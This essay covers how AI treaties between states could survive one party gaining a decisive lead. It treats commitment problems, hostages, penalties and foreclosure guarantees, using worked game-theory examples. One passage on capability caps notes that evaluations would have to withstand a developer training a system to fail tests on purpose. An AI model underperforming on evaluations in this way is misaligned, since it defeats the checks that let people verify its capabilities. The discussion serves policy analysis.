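# Designing AI treaty commitments that survive a shift in relative power

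## Why a promise made between equals may not outlast their equality

A treaty is a written agreement that binds its parties under international law. The AI treaties discussed here would bind governments in how they develop or use artificial intelligence, including how large a system anyone may train, who may inspect the data centres, how the parties divide the gains, and how they may not use AI against one another. Governments might sign such a treaty while they are roughly equal in AI, then discover a few years later that one of them has pulled far ahead and no longer needs the rest. Below, the leader is the party that comes to hold much stronger AI and the follower is the party that falls behind, though nobody knows for certain at signing which party will be which.

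Treaties are legally binding under the principle of *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"), but no world government exists to enforce them. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states but has no troops. The UN Security Council can enforce the court's judgments, though the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each hold a veto there.

In practice, states have to hold each other to their treaties. The simplest means is reciprocity, where the other parties stop complying if one does, so it loses the treaty's benefits. Reputation works over a longer time, since a government that breaks one agreement will have trouble getting the next. Both are backed by the other parties' power to withhold goods, impose sanctions or, in the extreme, fight. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney expects a treaty-breaker to face ostracism and worse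 prospects for trade and military cooperation, but he considers even that only a slight deterrent. All of these consequences depend on the others having something the treaty-breaker wants or fears, so a shift in relative power can remove almost all of them even though the treaty's text stays the same.

### The commitment problem

*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard account of why such promises fail. Because fighting is destructive, there should nearly always be a division of the stakes that both sides would prefer to war, in which each gets roughly what it expected to win plus a share of what the fighting would have destroyed. Private information sometimes prevents that bargain, because each government knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does and has reasons to misrepresent both. But two governments can also see the bargain, agree on its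 merits and still be unable to trust each other to keep it. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer fails because one of them will later have the reason and the power to break it.

Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers in a town with no sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Neither can make a promise of peace that the other should believe, because no one would enforce it. The usual remedy for distrust is to cooperate for as long as the other side does and punish it when it stops, but that fails here because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

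A power shift changes what each party could get by force or by going it alone, and so changes what each will accept. Fearon modelled it as a long series of periods. In each one, the rising state demands some share of the stakes, and the declining state either accepts or goes to war. The rising state's chance of winning a war starts at p₁, then climbs to p₂ and stays there. Once it is strong, it will demand p₂ + c(1 − δ), the largest share the declining state will concede without fighting. Here c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight both sides give to the next period relative to the present one. Before then, the most the rising state can offer is the entire stakes for the one period in which its rival is still strong. The rival attacks during that period if the offer is too little, which happens when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

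In this model, both sides know each other's motives and agree about who is stronger. The declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept after the rival has grown stronger", in Fearon's words, even if it does not expect an invasion. Better intelligence about the rival's intentions would not help, because the problem comes from the position the rival will be in once it is stronger.

### A worked example

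Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and whoever wins a war in the first period takes the prize in both. The follower has a 0.6 chance of winning a war in the first period but only a 0.1 chance in the second, because the leader has pulled ahead by then. War costs each side 0.1. As in Fearon's model, the rising side, here the leader, sets the terms in each period.

Fighting now gives the follower 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1. If it waits, the leader can give it at most the whole first-period prize, worth 1. In the second period the follower would get 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 = 0 by fighting, so the leader need not offer it anything. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0 = 1, and the follower fights.

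| Outcome | Follower | Leader | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Peace, and the leader takes the whole prize in the second period | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Peace, and the leader pays 0.1 in the second period | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

Peace is worth 2 in total and war only 1.8, so war wastes 0.2. The leader could prevent it with a believable promise to give the follower slightly more than 0.1 in the second period, since at exactly 0.1 the follower is indifferent between war and peace. The leader would then keep about 0.9, compared with the 0.7 it can expect from war, so it has good reason to make the promise in the first period. But in the second period it has equally good reason to keep the follower's share for itself, and the follower can foresee this.

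Whether the follower attacks depends heavily on who is assumed to set the terms. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Robert Powell (2006) argued that the most a rising state can credibly promise is everything there is to divide, minus what it could secure by fighting once it is strong. Here the leader could get 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war in the second period, so it could concede as much as 0.2 and still prefer peace. A follower that could extract the whole 0.2 would get 1.2 from waiting and 1.1 from fighting, so it would not go to war. But it would first have to convince the leader that it would start a war from which it expects to gain nothing. Fearon also saw that the declining side has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept the rising side's larger demands, it would keep its bargaining power in the second period and have no need to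 attack in the first.

If the follower's present chance of winning is 0.7 instead of 0.6, the assumption no longer matters. Fighting now is then worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to the follower, and no promise that the leader would later be willing to honour is worth that much. Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the power shift is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains under peace after each side gets what it could have got by fighting. Here the leader could secure 0.5 by war now and 0.8 by war later, a shift of 0.3, while the surplus is 2 − 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.2. With the original 0.6, the shift is only 0.1, which is smaller than the surplus of 0.2.

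The risk of preventive war depends on the size and speed of the shift in power and on how destructive war would be. Powell also modeled an indefinite contest between patient states. In that model, the follower fights when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the leader's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the leader's chance has to jump by more than 25 percentage points before preventive war is worthwhile for the follower. If war would destroy half, no jump is big enough.

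Fearon's historical cases are less clear-cut than his model. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for its safety, but a stronger Russia would have been tempted to push there anyway, and Fearon thinks nobody proposed such a deal because nobody could have enforced it. He claims that this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk a war, not that it produced the war alone. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press them for more, and the Winter War followed. The Finnish case is a warning for AI treaties in particular, because a state that agrees to slow its training runs or open its data centres may weaken itself by complying, and then face a stronger partner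 at the next round of talks.

Because a rising state gains by avoiding war, it can have an incentive to give away or limit some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon sees this incentive behind the old European practice of "compensation," in which a power that gained territory allowed its rivals matching gains. The rising state needs a credible commitment, a promise that others believe because keeping it will still be the promiser's best or only option when the time comes. It should arrange that commitment while it still has something to fear from its rivals.

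### How AI could move the odds

AI may cause a large shift in power because it can speed up AI research. Engineers at AI companies already use existing systems to help develop the next ones. If AI takes over more of that work, whoever has the better systems will improve them faster, and a small lead could grow into a much larger one. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest (2026) describe this compounding as one way America could acquire powerful AI well before anyone else, though they give it only "some chance".

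The same lead in time can also matter more as AI progress speeds up. If the capability of the best systems doubles every year, a rival six months behind has about 70 percent of the leader's capability. If AI speeds up its own development until capability doubles every month, a rival six months behind has only 1/64 of it. These rates are only illustrative, and capability has no single agreed unit, but a delay that governments could ignore at one rate of progress might be fatal at another.

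But progress may be gradual enough for others to keep up. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out that military advantage is always relative, so if superintelligence (AI far beyond human performance at nearly every cognitive task) brought only steady improvement, other states could run their own projects and stay near parity. They add that AI might spread through economies as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, in which case the state that led in development would not necessarily hold a decisive military advantage. In Powell's terms, a slow spread keeps the shift in any one period small.

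### Three stages of dependence

How far a power shift loosens a treaty depends on what the leader still needs from everyone else. It helps to distinguish three stages.

In stage one the leader still needs other states' supplies and markets. Advanced chips are made with suppliers in several countries, and AI companies want foreign customers. A leader that breaks its promise can lose machines, materials or sales, so reciprocity and sanctions still work on it.

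In stage two, the leader only needs the others not to attack it. It can make its own chips and no longer needs foreign markets, so a trade embargo would be an annoyance at most. But a nuclear-armed follower could still do it terrible damage.

In stage three, the leader needs nothing from the other parties, because it can supply itself and can defeat or block any attack they might make.

Stage three amounts to what the literature calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can secure its preferred outcome against all others and keep doing so. Delaney observes that, by definition, the international community could no longer meaningfully constrain such a state, even if it reneged on treaties it signed before gaining the advantage. Patell and Guest, slightly less absolute, think a government might still prefer being a beacon of prosperity to ruling as a tyrant. Concern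 for its reputation would then give it some reason to keep a promise, though probably too little to make the promise credible without other support.

### Is stage three realistic?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Katzke and Futerman, predicts that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases a theory of deterrence on this prospect and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. As Barnett and Scher summarise the idea in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), states would threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, and the threat alone might keep progress slow. Delaney puts the chance that a state which alone develops superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage at more than 50 percent. He thinks the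 state might outgrow the rest of the world economically, invent new weapons, or find a way to neutralise its rivals' ability to strike back after a nuclear attack.

Skeptics of a decisive advantage argue most strongly against the nuclear route. Patell and Guest cite Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, and Coates, for the view that a decisive advantage requires reducing the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptable level, which depends on many demanding technical conditions. Coates concludes that sole possession of powerful AI is unlikely to produce such an advantage. For example, suppose that the follower can still launch 100 warheads after a surprise attack, and that the leader's defences stop each one independently with a probability of 99 percent. The chance that none gets through is about 37 percent. Even at 99.9 percent per warhead it is about 90 percent, which leaves a one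 in ten chance of losing at least one city. Katzke and Futerman note that the United States is unwilling to risk a single major city in a war with China that it might otherwise win. A reader who commented on Delaney's essay, after looking into the question for some time, put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10 percent, and Barnett and Scher list converting an AI lead into a decisive advantage among the difficult steps for any national project.

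These arguments concern machines that do not exist, and the gap between 50 percent and 10 percent reflects judgement more than data. The doubters' case is more concrete, because they can name what the leader would have to destroy or intercept, while the believers rely on inventions that nobody can yet describe. Even if the doubters are right, a treaty could still collapse in stage two with the nuclear balance intact. Nuclear weapons deter attacks on a state's survival, but a follower is unlikely to start a nuclear war because the leader trained a larger system than the treaty allowed or stopped paying out a share of its AI revenue.

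Fear of stage three can do damage even if stage three is impossible. Patell and Guest argue that if rivals perceive American AI as a severe enough threat, the risk that they take extreme preventive action may rise. Katzke and Futerman stress that any attack would have to come before the advantage arrived. It might be a cyber operation or a limited conventional strike on data centres and chip plants, which an attacker could hope to keep from escalating. The attacker would face the follower's choice in the worked example, between acting at 0.6 and waiting for 0.1. A rival needs less reassurance to hold back if it doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course for one, or that Washington would use it to threaten other states' survival. Patell and Guest think that such doubts are likely in practice and make the problem more tractable than the worst case suggests.

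### The gap between the United States and China

Most of these authors have the United States and China in mind, and the United States is ahead. Patell and Guest credit it with several advantages in AI development, but Katzke and Futerman, writing in December 2024, thought China might be able to mount a competitive project. In late 2026 the plainest sign of the gap is the chip trade. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the United States will restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). President Trump wants to sell China only "older chips" and said he could accept selling none, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), but he also conceded that China makes chips too and would make whatever it couldn't buy. Washington's lead thus rests partly on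 chips it can withhold, and withholding them gives Beijing a reason to build replacements. The chip trade is an indirect measure of the gap and doesn't show how many months separate the two countries' best models.

Both countries are still in stage one. They have agreed to set up a "Board of Trade" to settle mutual tariff cuts on $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction, and Bessent says the American aim is to "de-risk, not to decouple" (quoted in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But some policies push towards greater independence. Trump has announced penalties for American companies that try to build data centres abroad, which would keep more American compute in the country and out of other governments' reach.

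### Where negotiation stands

The United States and China enter December 2026 with no binding AI treaty of this kind. The White House accord of September is voluntary and domestic; its signatories were the president and American technology firms, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026). China's commerce ministry said that the two governments held a first round on AI within their trade talks that month, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The Washington summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, also in September, ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*, but it produced a standing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the statements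 in which both governments promised another exchange by November. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed, on Bessent's account, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI systems make. The next day Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ reported that the content of the guardrails, the timetable for negotiating them and how they would apply to the two countries were not public. The two presidents may meet for a fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

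## What can hold a party that no longer fears the others

If Washington and Beijing turn their "joint guardrails" into a treaty, each will want to know whether the other could walk away from it. From here on, a commitment is enforceable if, when one side wants to break it, somebody can and will make breaking it worse for that side than keeping it, or that side is no longer able to break it.

Any treaty would legally bind a leader in stage three, but the other parties couldn't enforce it. Making the treaty verifiable, so that they can find out whether the leader is keeping it, would not be enough. In a country with working courts, a verifiable commitment is nearly an enforceable one, because anyone who can prove a breach can ask a judge to act on it. Between states, inspectors might find twice the permitted number of chips in the leader's data centres and publish the finding, and the leader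 could carry on as before. Verification still matters, because nobody can punish a breach they don't know about.

In stage three, a follower may get nothing more from the leader than a sincere promise, meaning one the leader intends to keep, and that might be enough for a while. But the follower can't observe sincerity, and the government that made the promise may be out of office when it falls due. An enforceable commitment becomes credible only when the other parties can see that it is enforceable. For example, a lock on a weapon won't reassure a follower that has no evidence the lock works.

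### Bargains without a court

*Contract Law and the State of Nature* (Kronman, 1985) discusses four devices for people who, like states, have no judge to enforce their agreements: hostages, collateral, tying one's own hands, and union, in which the parties merge.

A hostage matters a great deal to the person who gives it and little or nothing to the person who holds it, whereas both sides value collateral about equally (Parisi 2017). Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* shows why this difference matters, using the example of a buyer who agrees to take a hundred bushels of rice in a month at ten dollars a bushel. The seller worries that the buyer will back out if someone else offers rice at eight dollars, and so asks for a deposit. But the deposit gives the seller a new reason to cheat, by keeping the money and selling the rice to someone else. If the buyer leaves his eldest son with the seller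 instead, the seller gains nothing by keeping the boy, and the buyer still has a strong reason to pay. For the same reason, Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, advises a king who loves his two daughters equally to offer the ugly one.

A hostage has the drawback that it doesn't compensate its holder if the other party backs out. Williamson worked this out for a supplier who must buy special equipment to serve a single customer. If the equipment costs 100 and making the goods costs another 50, the price is 150. If the customer posts a bond of 100, which the supplier keeps if the customer cancels, the supplier breaks even either way. The customer will cancel only if the goods turn out to be worth less to it than the 50 they cost to make, in which case making them would be a waste. If the bond is worth less to the supplier than to the customer, the customer has the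 same reason not to cancel, but the supplier risks a loss and will charge more to cover it.

Money seems ideal as a bond only if the supplier holding it behaves well. Williamson notes that the supplier might provoke a cancellation to keep the bond, pretend to have spent more on equipment than it did, or haggle over whatever the contract left out. An AI treaty would have the same problem, because most of what a leader could put up, chips above all, is as useful to the follower as to the leader, which makes it collateral. A follower holding it would be partly compensated if the leader broke its word, but would always be tempted to claim that the leader had.

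Hostages can also fail because the holder misjudges how much the other side values them. In a Norse myth that Friedman retells, the gods want to bind the wolf Fenrir and promise to free him if he can't break the fetter. Fenrir doesn't trust them, so the god Tyr offers his right hand as a hostage, which Fenrir may bite off if they cheat. They cheat because they care more about binding the wolf than saving the hand. Friedman also describes John Marshal, whom King Stephen besieged at Newbury during the English civil war of the 12th century. John promised to surrender the castle if no relief came in three days, gave his son William as a hostage, and used the time to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he could have more sons.

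Stephen couldn't bring himself to do it. An unsigned online summary of Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983), an article on hostages in trade, rejects the whole approach for this kind of reason. It argues that all that matters is whether the holder would still want to carry out the forfeit once the other side had broken its word. That seems too harsh on collateral, since a supplier will happily keep a cash bond, but it is a serious objection to hostages that only the giver values. A follower whose only sanction was to destroy something of the leader's would gain nothing by doing it after the breach, and might fear the leader's response.

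A party that no longer fears the others can bind itself to a treaty by making breach impossible, so that nobody has to punish it. The standard illustration, which also appears in *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Thomas Schelling, who did most to develop the idea, wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In an AI treaty, the leader would bind itself to restraint. The other side must be able to see that the leader has done so, and the leader must have no way to undo it.

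Merging the parties removes the conflict between them. In Williamson's trade case, the customer buys the supplier, so there is no separate party left to cheat. For states, the nearest equivalent is a single joint AI project, but their conflict may continue as a dispute over who controls it.

### What a large lead does to these devices

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could credibly promise not to use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another state's survival, which they call "trampling". They see two difficulties that are worse here than in ordinary diplomacy.

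Whatever the leader does now to commit itself must still constrain it when it is much stronger. A sum of money that looks large today might be trivial to a country whose economy powerful AI has transformed. A government's behavior while others can still hurt it is also weak evidence of how it will behave when they can't.

The type-shift problem is that the leader's wishes can change. The usual models of signalling between states give each state a fixed "type", which here means how much it would want to exploit a decisive advantage, but governments change hands and officials change their minds. Patell and Guest suggest appointing people with long records of restraint. However, no official has ever held power on this scale, and a follower may reasonably expect such power to corrupt them.

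The leader could respond by taking on costs, which Kai Quek classifies by when a state incurs them and whether its later conduct affects them.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | If it keeps its promise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only after a breach | It pays nothing | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk | At the start | The money is gone anyway | Building a military base abroad |
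| Installment | Later, whatever it does | It pays anyway | Running the base for years |
| Reducible | At the start | It gets the cost back | A deposit with a third party |

"Tying hands" has a weaker meaning in this table than in the chicken game. The leader can still break its promise but will be worse off if it does. Patell and Guest call the stronger version a foreclosure guarantee, a step taken now that removes a future option, so that keeping the promise no longer depends on the leader's willingness.

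### The leader's choice, step by step

Patell and Guest test the four costs in a simple game between a leader and a follower. A restrained leader gains nothing from using an advantage against the follower, while an aggressive leader gains V. Only the leader knows which type it is. The leader first chooses a commitment with a cost of m. The follower sees the commitment and either attacks, at a cost of c to each side, or waits. If the follower waits, the leader acquires a decisive advantage and decides whether to use it against the follower. If the leader holds back, both sides score zero, apart from any cost the leader owes regardless. If the leader uses its advantage, the follower suffers a loss L, which is larger than c.

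This example uses V = 60, L = 100 and c = 20, and starts from the leader's last decision. With a tying-hands cost, an aggressive leader gets V − m if it breaks its promise, where m is the penalty, and nothing if it keeps it. It will keep the promise only if m is at least V. With a penalty of 70, breaking the promise would leave it 10 worse off, so it keeps it. With a penalty of 50, it would gain 10 by breaking the promise, so it breaks it.

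With the penalty at 70, both kinds of leader make the commitment, and the follower sees this and doesn't attack. The follower can't tell from the commitment which kind of leader it faces, but it doesn't need to, because either kind will keep the promise.

A sunk cost, by contrast, gives the leader no reason to keep its promise. Suppose the leader burns 10 at the start. Once it has the advantage, that 10 is gone whether or not it keeps the promise, so an aggressive leader compares 60 from breaking the promise with nothing from keeping it, and breaks it. Burning the money also doesn't show the follower that the leader is well-meaning. An aggressive leader would pay up to 80 to avoid a war costing 20 and then collect 60, while a restrained leader would pay no more than 20 to avoid the war. Any sum large enough to deter the aggressive leader would therefore deter the restrained one too.

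Installment costs fail in the same way, because the leader owes them no matter what it does with its advantage. Like sunk costs, they may still help indirectly. Patell and Guest think voters might be angrier at a government that broke a promise after spending heavily on it.

Reducible costs pass the test at the same threshold as tying hands. A leader that deposits 70 gets it all back if it keeps its word and loses it if it doesn't, so an aggressive leader ends up with a net loss of 10 if it dominates the follower. In Patell and Guest's version of the game, the leader also loses the deposit if the follower attacks. Because the leader has already handed over the deposit, the penalty doesn't depend on angry voters or on foreign governments that still have some leverage over the leader. However, such deposits have almost never been used to show restraint, and Patell and Guest doubt that any politically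 acceptable sum would match the gains from dominance.

A commitment does reveal the leader's type in one case. Suppose an aggressive leader assigns a loss r to leaving its advantage unused, because the follower might catch up. If r is at least c and the penalty m is at least V + c, the leader prefers war now to making the promise. With the numbers above, r must be at least 20 and m at least 80. The follower then learns from the leader's refusal that it is aggressive, and attacks.

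The great advantage of a foreclosure guarantee over any penalty is that it removes the leader's last decision, so the size of V no longer matters. But the guarantee has to close every route to the same end. Even if the leader's AI systems could not help it attack anyone, they might still help it invent weapons that could be used in an attack, or build successor systems without the restriction.

The condition that m must be at least V is easier to meet for some promises than for others. Patell and Guest chose the hardest case, where V is the value a government places on world dominance. A leader that stopped paying out a promised share of its AI revenue would gain only that share, so a much smaller penalty could deter it. A treaty with many obligations therefore needs a separate comparison of m and V for each one.

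### How much reassurance is enough

The follower loses c in the war if it attacks, and if it waits, it loses L with probability q, its estimate of the chance that the leader will exploit its advantage. It attacks only if q × L > c, or equivalently q > c/L. If L is 100 and c is 20, the threshold is 20 percent. A device that brings the follower's estimate below that is enough to prevent the attack, even if the follower remains quite worried.

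Patell and Guest derive the rule for the type-shift problem, where q is the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive before it gains the advantage, but the arithmetic is the same whatever the source of the doubt. A follower might assign a 50 percent chance to each of three things, that a decisive advantage is possible, that this rival will get one, and that the rival would use it. The product is 12.5 percent, and the follower holds back without any device. A more frightened follower might put the same three chances at 80, 70 and 90 percent, which multiply to about 50 percent. A device would then have to lower the chance that the rival would use its advantage from 90 to about 35 percent.

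The dividing line depends heavily on the cost of an attack and its chance of success. If the follower could sabotage the leader's data centres by a cyberattack that cost it only 2, it would tolerate no more than a 2 percent risk. If an attack had only an even chance of working, the follower would tolerate twice the risk, or 40 percent instead of 20 in the example, because a failed attack would incur the cost without removing the danger. Patell and Guest add that a follower may expect the leader's advantage to be temporary, in which case the device need only last until the follower catches up.

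But this threshold is about preventing war. A follower that puts the risk at 15 percent will wait, and sometimes that will be a mistake. Its decision to wait does not make the leader any less able to break the promise later. For the promise to survive the power shift, the leader must then either face a penalty of at least V or be unable to break it.

### Five tests

The game treats the penalty as certain, as though it would arrive in full the moment the leader broke its word. Real devices can lose some or all of their force between signing and breach. Five questions bring out most of the ways this can happen:

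1. *Who physically holds the thing?* A leader strong enough to overpower the follower may be strong enough to take back whatever it left with someone else. Patell and Guest raise this about assets held by a third party.
2. *Does it keep its value to the leader as the leader grows?* The penalty has to be worth at least V to the leader as it will be, and growth can shrink the first number while raising the second.
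3. *How long would substitution take?* Substitution is the leader's building of a replacement (new chips, new models, new sites) that lies outside the device meant to bind it. John Marshal's hammer and anvil were a threat of substitution. A leader that needs two years to build replacements but starts two years before it breaks its promise has nothing left to lose by then.
4. *Who must act to enforce, and could the leader stop them?* Stephen had the boy in his hands and did nothing. An enforcer may also be open to bribes or threats, or need the agreement of a body where the leader has a veto.
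5. *Would the others see a breach in time?* They have to know both that the AI systems they can inspect comply and that the leader has no others hidden away, and they have to know it while the penalty can still hurt.

A weak answer to any one question weakens the whole device. Suppose a deposit is worth 100 to the leader at signing and 80 by the time it is tempted to cheat. If the others have a 90 percent chance of noticing in time, and the holder has a 70 percent chance of keeping the deposit, the expected penalty is about 50. An aggressive leader with 60 to gain would break its promise, even though the deposit looked more than large enough at signing. The answers also change as the leader becomes less dependent on others, so a device that works while it still needs foreign suppliers can be worthless afterwards.

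### Reputation as a sanction

Damage to reputation is the oldest penalty for breaking a treaty and the easiest to set up. It is a tying-hands cost, which the leader incurs only if it breaks its word. Some evidence suggests that it can work for promises of restraint as well as for threats. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), which concluded that the prospect of reputational damage can make assurances credible, and work by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, which found that a state with a record of restraint can more easily reassure others.

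Reputation does well on the first question, because a leader's good name exists in other people's opinions and the leader can't recover it by force. It does worse on the second, because a good name is useful for what others will do in response, such as lend, trade or sign the next agreement. Masten and Prufer (2014), writing about trade beyond the reach of governments in medieval Europe, observe that people with no stake in a continuing relationship have little incentive to honour their deals. A leader's stake shrinks as it moves through the three stages of dependence, because it can produce substitutes for what its reputation used to get from others.

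Enforcement is spread across many foreign governments, which makes it hard for the leading country to block outright. But each government has to give up its own dealings with the richest country in the world to punish it, and some will prefer to let others go first. At home, as Patell and Guest point out, it isn't clear that American voters would want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States came out ahead.

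They suggest increasing the domestic political consequences of using force by requiring the president to consult Congress first. Such a requirement is hard to draft. The executive branch argued that the 2011 air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities" under the existing law, and that the 2018 strikes in Syria were not war in the constitutional sense. A 2014 bill that didn't pass would have covered operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack with weapons designed by AI might involve no soldiers and end within an afternoon. Covert action is even harder to cover, because in "extraordinary circumstances" the president can limit notice to eight members of Congress. Reputation does badly on the fifth question in all such cases, since people can't think worse of a government for something they haven't heard about, and the damage may be done by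 the time they hear.

Even a leader that needs nobody has something to lose by breaking a treaty because, as Patell and Guest argue, it may prefer admiration to tyranny. It might also doubt that its advantage will last. If it expects the others to catch up in ten years, it has to think about how they will treat it then, and having broken a treaty will not help.

A small penalty for breaking a promise can prevent a war when the follower is unsure how much the leader would gain by breaking it. Suppose the follower thinks there is a 55 percent chance that the leader would gain nothing, a 30 percent chance that it would gain 10, and a 15 percent chance that it would gain 60. With no penalty, the follower puts the risk of a broken promise at 45 percent and attacks. If the leader would lose just 15 in reputation, it would break the promise only if it had 60 to gain. The risk then falls to 15 percent,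 and the follower does not attack.

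## Preventing a lead or restraining the leader

In Patell and Guest's game, the leader's advantage is a given, so the most a follower can get is a promise about how the leader will use it. A follower could instead ask for a promise that nobody will get that far ahead. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, separate these two promises. Under a balance-of-power guarantee, no party gets far ahead, so AI leaves the balance between the major states roughly as it was. Under a sovereignty guarantee, a party that does get ahead will not threaten the others' independence, above all by making their nuclear weapons useless. A state whose economy grew to ten times the size of its rivals' could still keep a sovereignty guarantee, but it would have broken a balance-of-power guarantee years earlier.

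That difference in timing affects enforcement. A state breaks a balance-of-power guarantee while it is still pulling ahead, when it probably still buys foreign machines or fears foreign missiles, so the others can punish it. It breaks a sovereignty guarantee only once it has the lead. By stage three, the sovereignty guarantee would need a foreclosure guarantee to back it up.

### Ways to keep a balance

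The simplest way to keep states level is to cap the inputs to each AI system, such as its size, its training data or the number of calculations used to train it. Inspectors could check such caps fairly easily, and rules built into the chips could enforce them. But researchers keep finding better algorithms, which get more out of the same inputs. If better methods cut the calculations needed for a given result by two-thirds every year, then two years after the parties signed, a training run at the cap would achieve what would have taken nine times as many calculations at signing.

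States could also cap the total number of AI chips in each country's data centres. Aarne and Petrie think tracking the chip supply chain would be enough to police the cap, with no special hardware. The cap would stop a state with more chips from using them to run more AI research, but it would also limit how much AI its hospitals and banks could use.

A cap on capability would more directly limit what followers fear. Each system would have to score below an agreed limit on tests of, say, hacking or weapons design. The tests would have to work even if a developer tried to cheat, perhaps by training its system to fail on purpose. Aarne and Petrie consider such testing technically very difficult. Each state could also still run as many copies of a permitted system as its chips allowed.

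A treaty could require the leader to share its best models instead of restraining everyone. The others could run these models privately on their own chips but could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards, and the leader could not take the models back. In principle, the leader's chips could block a new model from running until the others had it, but Aarne and Petrie think this would probably need a trusted third party to hold the model in the meantime. They think it more likely that states would simply expect each other to share, perhaps at a market price, and would punish a refusal by ordinary means.

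The last of these options is a mutual veto. In its simplest form, each bloc can switch off much of the others' AI compute, for example by declining to renew a licence that the chips need to keep working. A narrower veto would cover only training runs that advance the frontier, or very large new deployments, but would be harder to build. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use the veto often. It is meant to give a state that has fallen behind leverage to get the leader to slow down or share technology. But a state could also use it to demand concessions unrelated to AI.

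They also suggest a single shared project for all frontier development and an agreement to keep armed forces at about their present size, with no mass production of drones. Limits on forces would do little against a leader whose advantage lay in hacking or persuasion, because neither needs new hardware that inspectors could count.

### What a sovereignty guarantee would cover

A sovereignty guarantee could be a promise not to develop anything that undermines other states' nuclear deterrents. For foreseeable weapons, such as much better missile defence, this is ordinary arms control, like the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences. Ruling out weapons that nobody has thought of yet would mean monitoring a country's entire research effort. Aarne and Petrie point out that this may be less impractical than it sounds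 if AI systems on monitored chips do most of the research, but it would be very intrusive.

The leader could also promise not to deploy powerful non-nuclear weapons for attack, which would protect states that have no nuclear weapons. Aarne and Petrie imagine drones whose controlling AI refuses to take part in offensive operations, and count this among the most speculative ideas in their report. Defining an offensive operation is difficult, since a strike on a missile launcher inside enemy territory might count as defence, and working out what the promise would require of the AI is a separate problem.

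A sovereignty guarantee appeals to a leader mainly because the leader can keep getting richer. Patell and Guest also see a precedent for this kind of restraint. At points in the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable, even though this somewhat reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

### Who wants which promise, and when

Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to "vastly prefer" a sovereignty guarantee, if they can make one credible. But the follower can only name the dangers it foresees at signing. By the time the leader's AI invents something nobody foresaw, the follower may be too far behind in wealth and technology to have much to bargain with. If it still has nuclear weapons, it could demand a balance-of-power guarantee then, but from a weaker position. Followers therefore do better to press for one early, while their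 armies and markets still give them leverage.

The likely leader has a reason to stall, because each year of delay weakens the follower's bargaining position. A state that doesn't know whether it will lead or follow has a reason to accept a balance-of-power guarantee as insurance, but the United States is already ahead, so it has less reason to accept one than it would in a closer race.

### Bargaining over power itself

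The idea behind a balance-of-power guarantee predates concern about AI. In most models of preventive war, states bargain over territory or money while their relative power changes on its own. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) lets them also bargain over the resources that determine who would win a war. In its basic model, war never happens, however large or fast the shift in power, because the rising state can hand over some of its future strength in advance.

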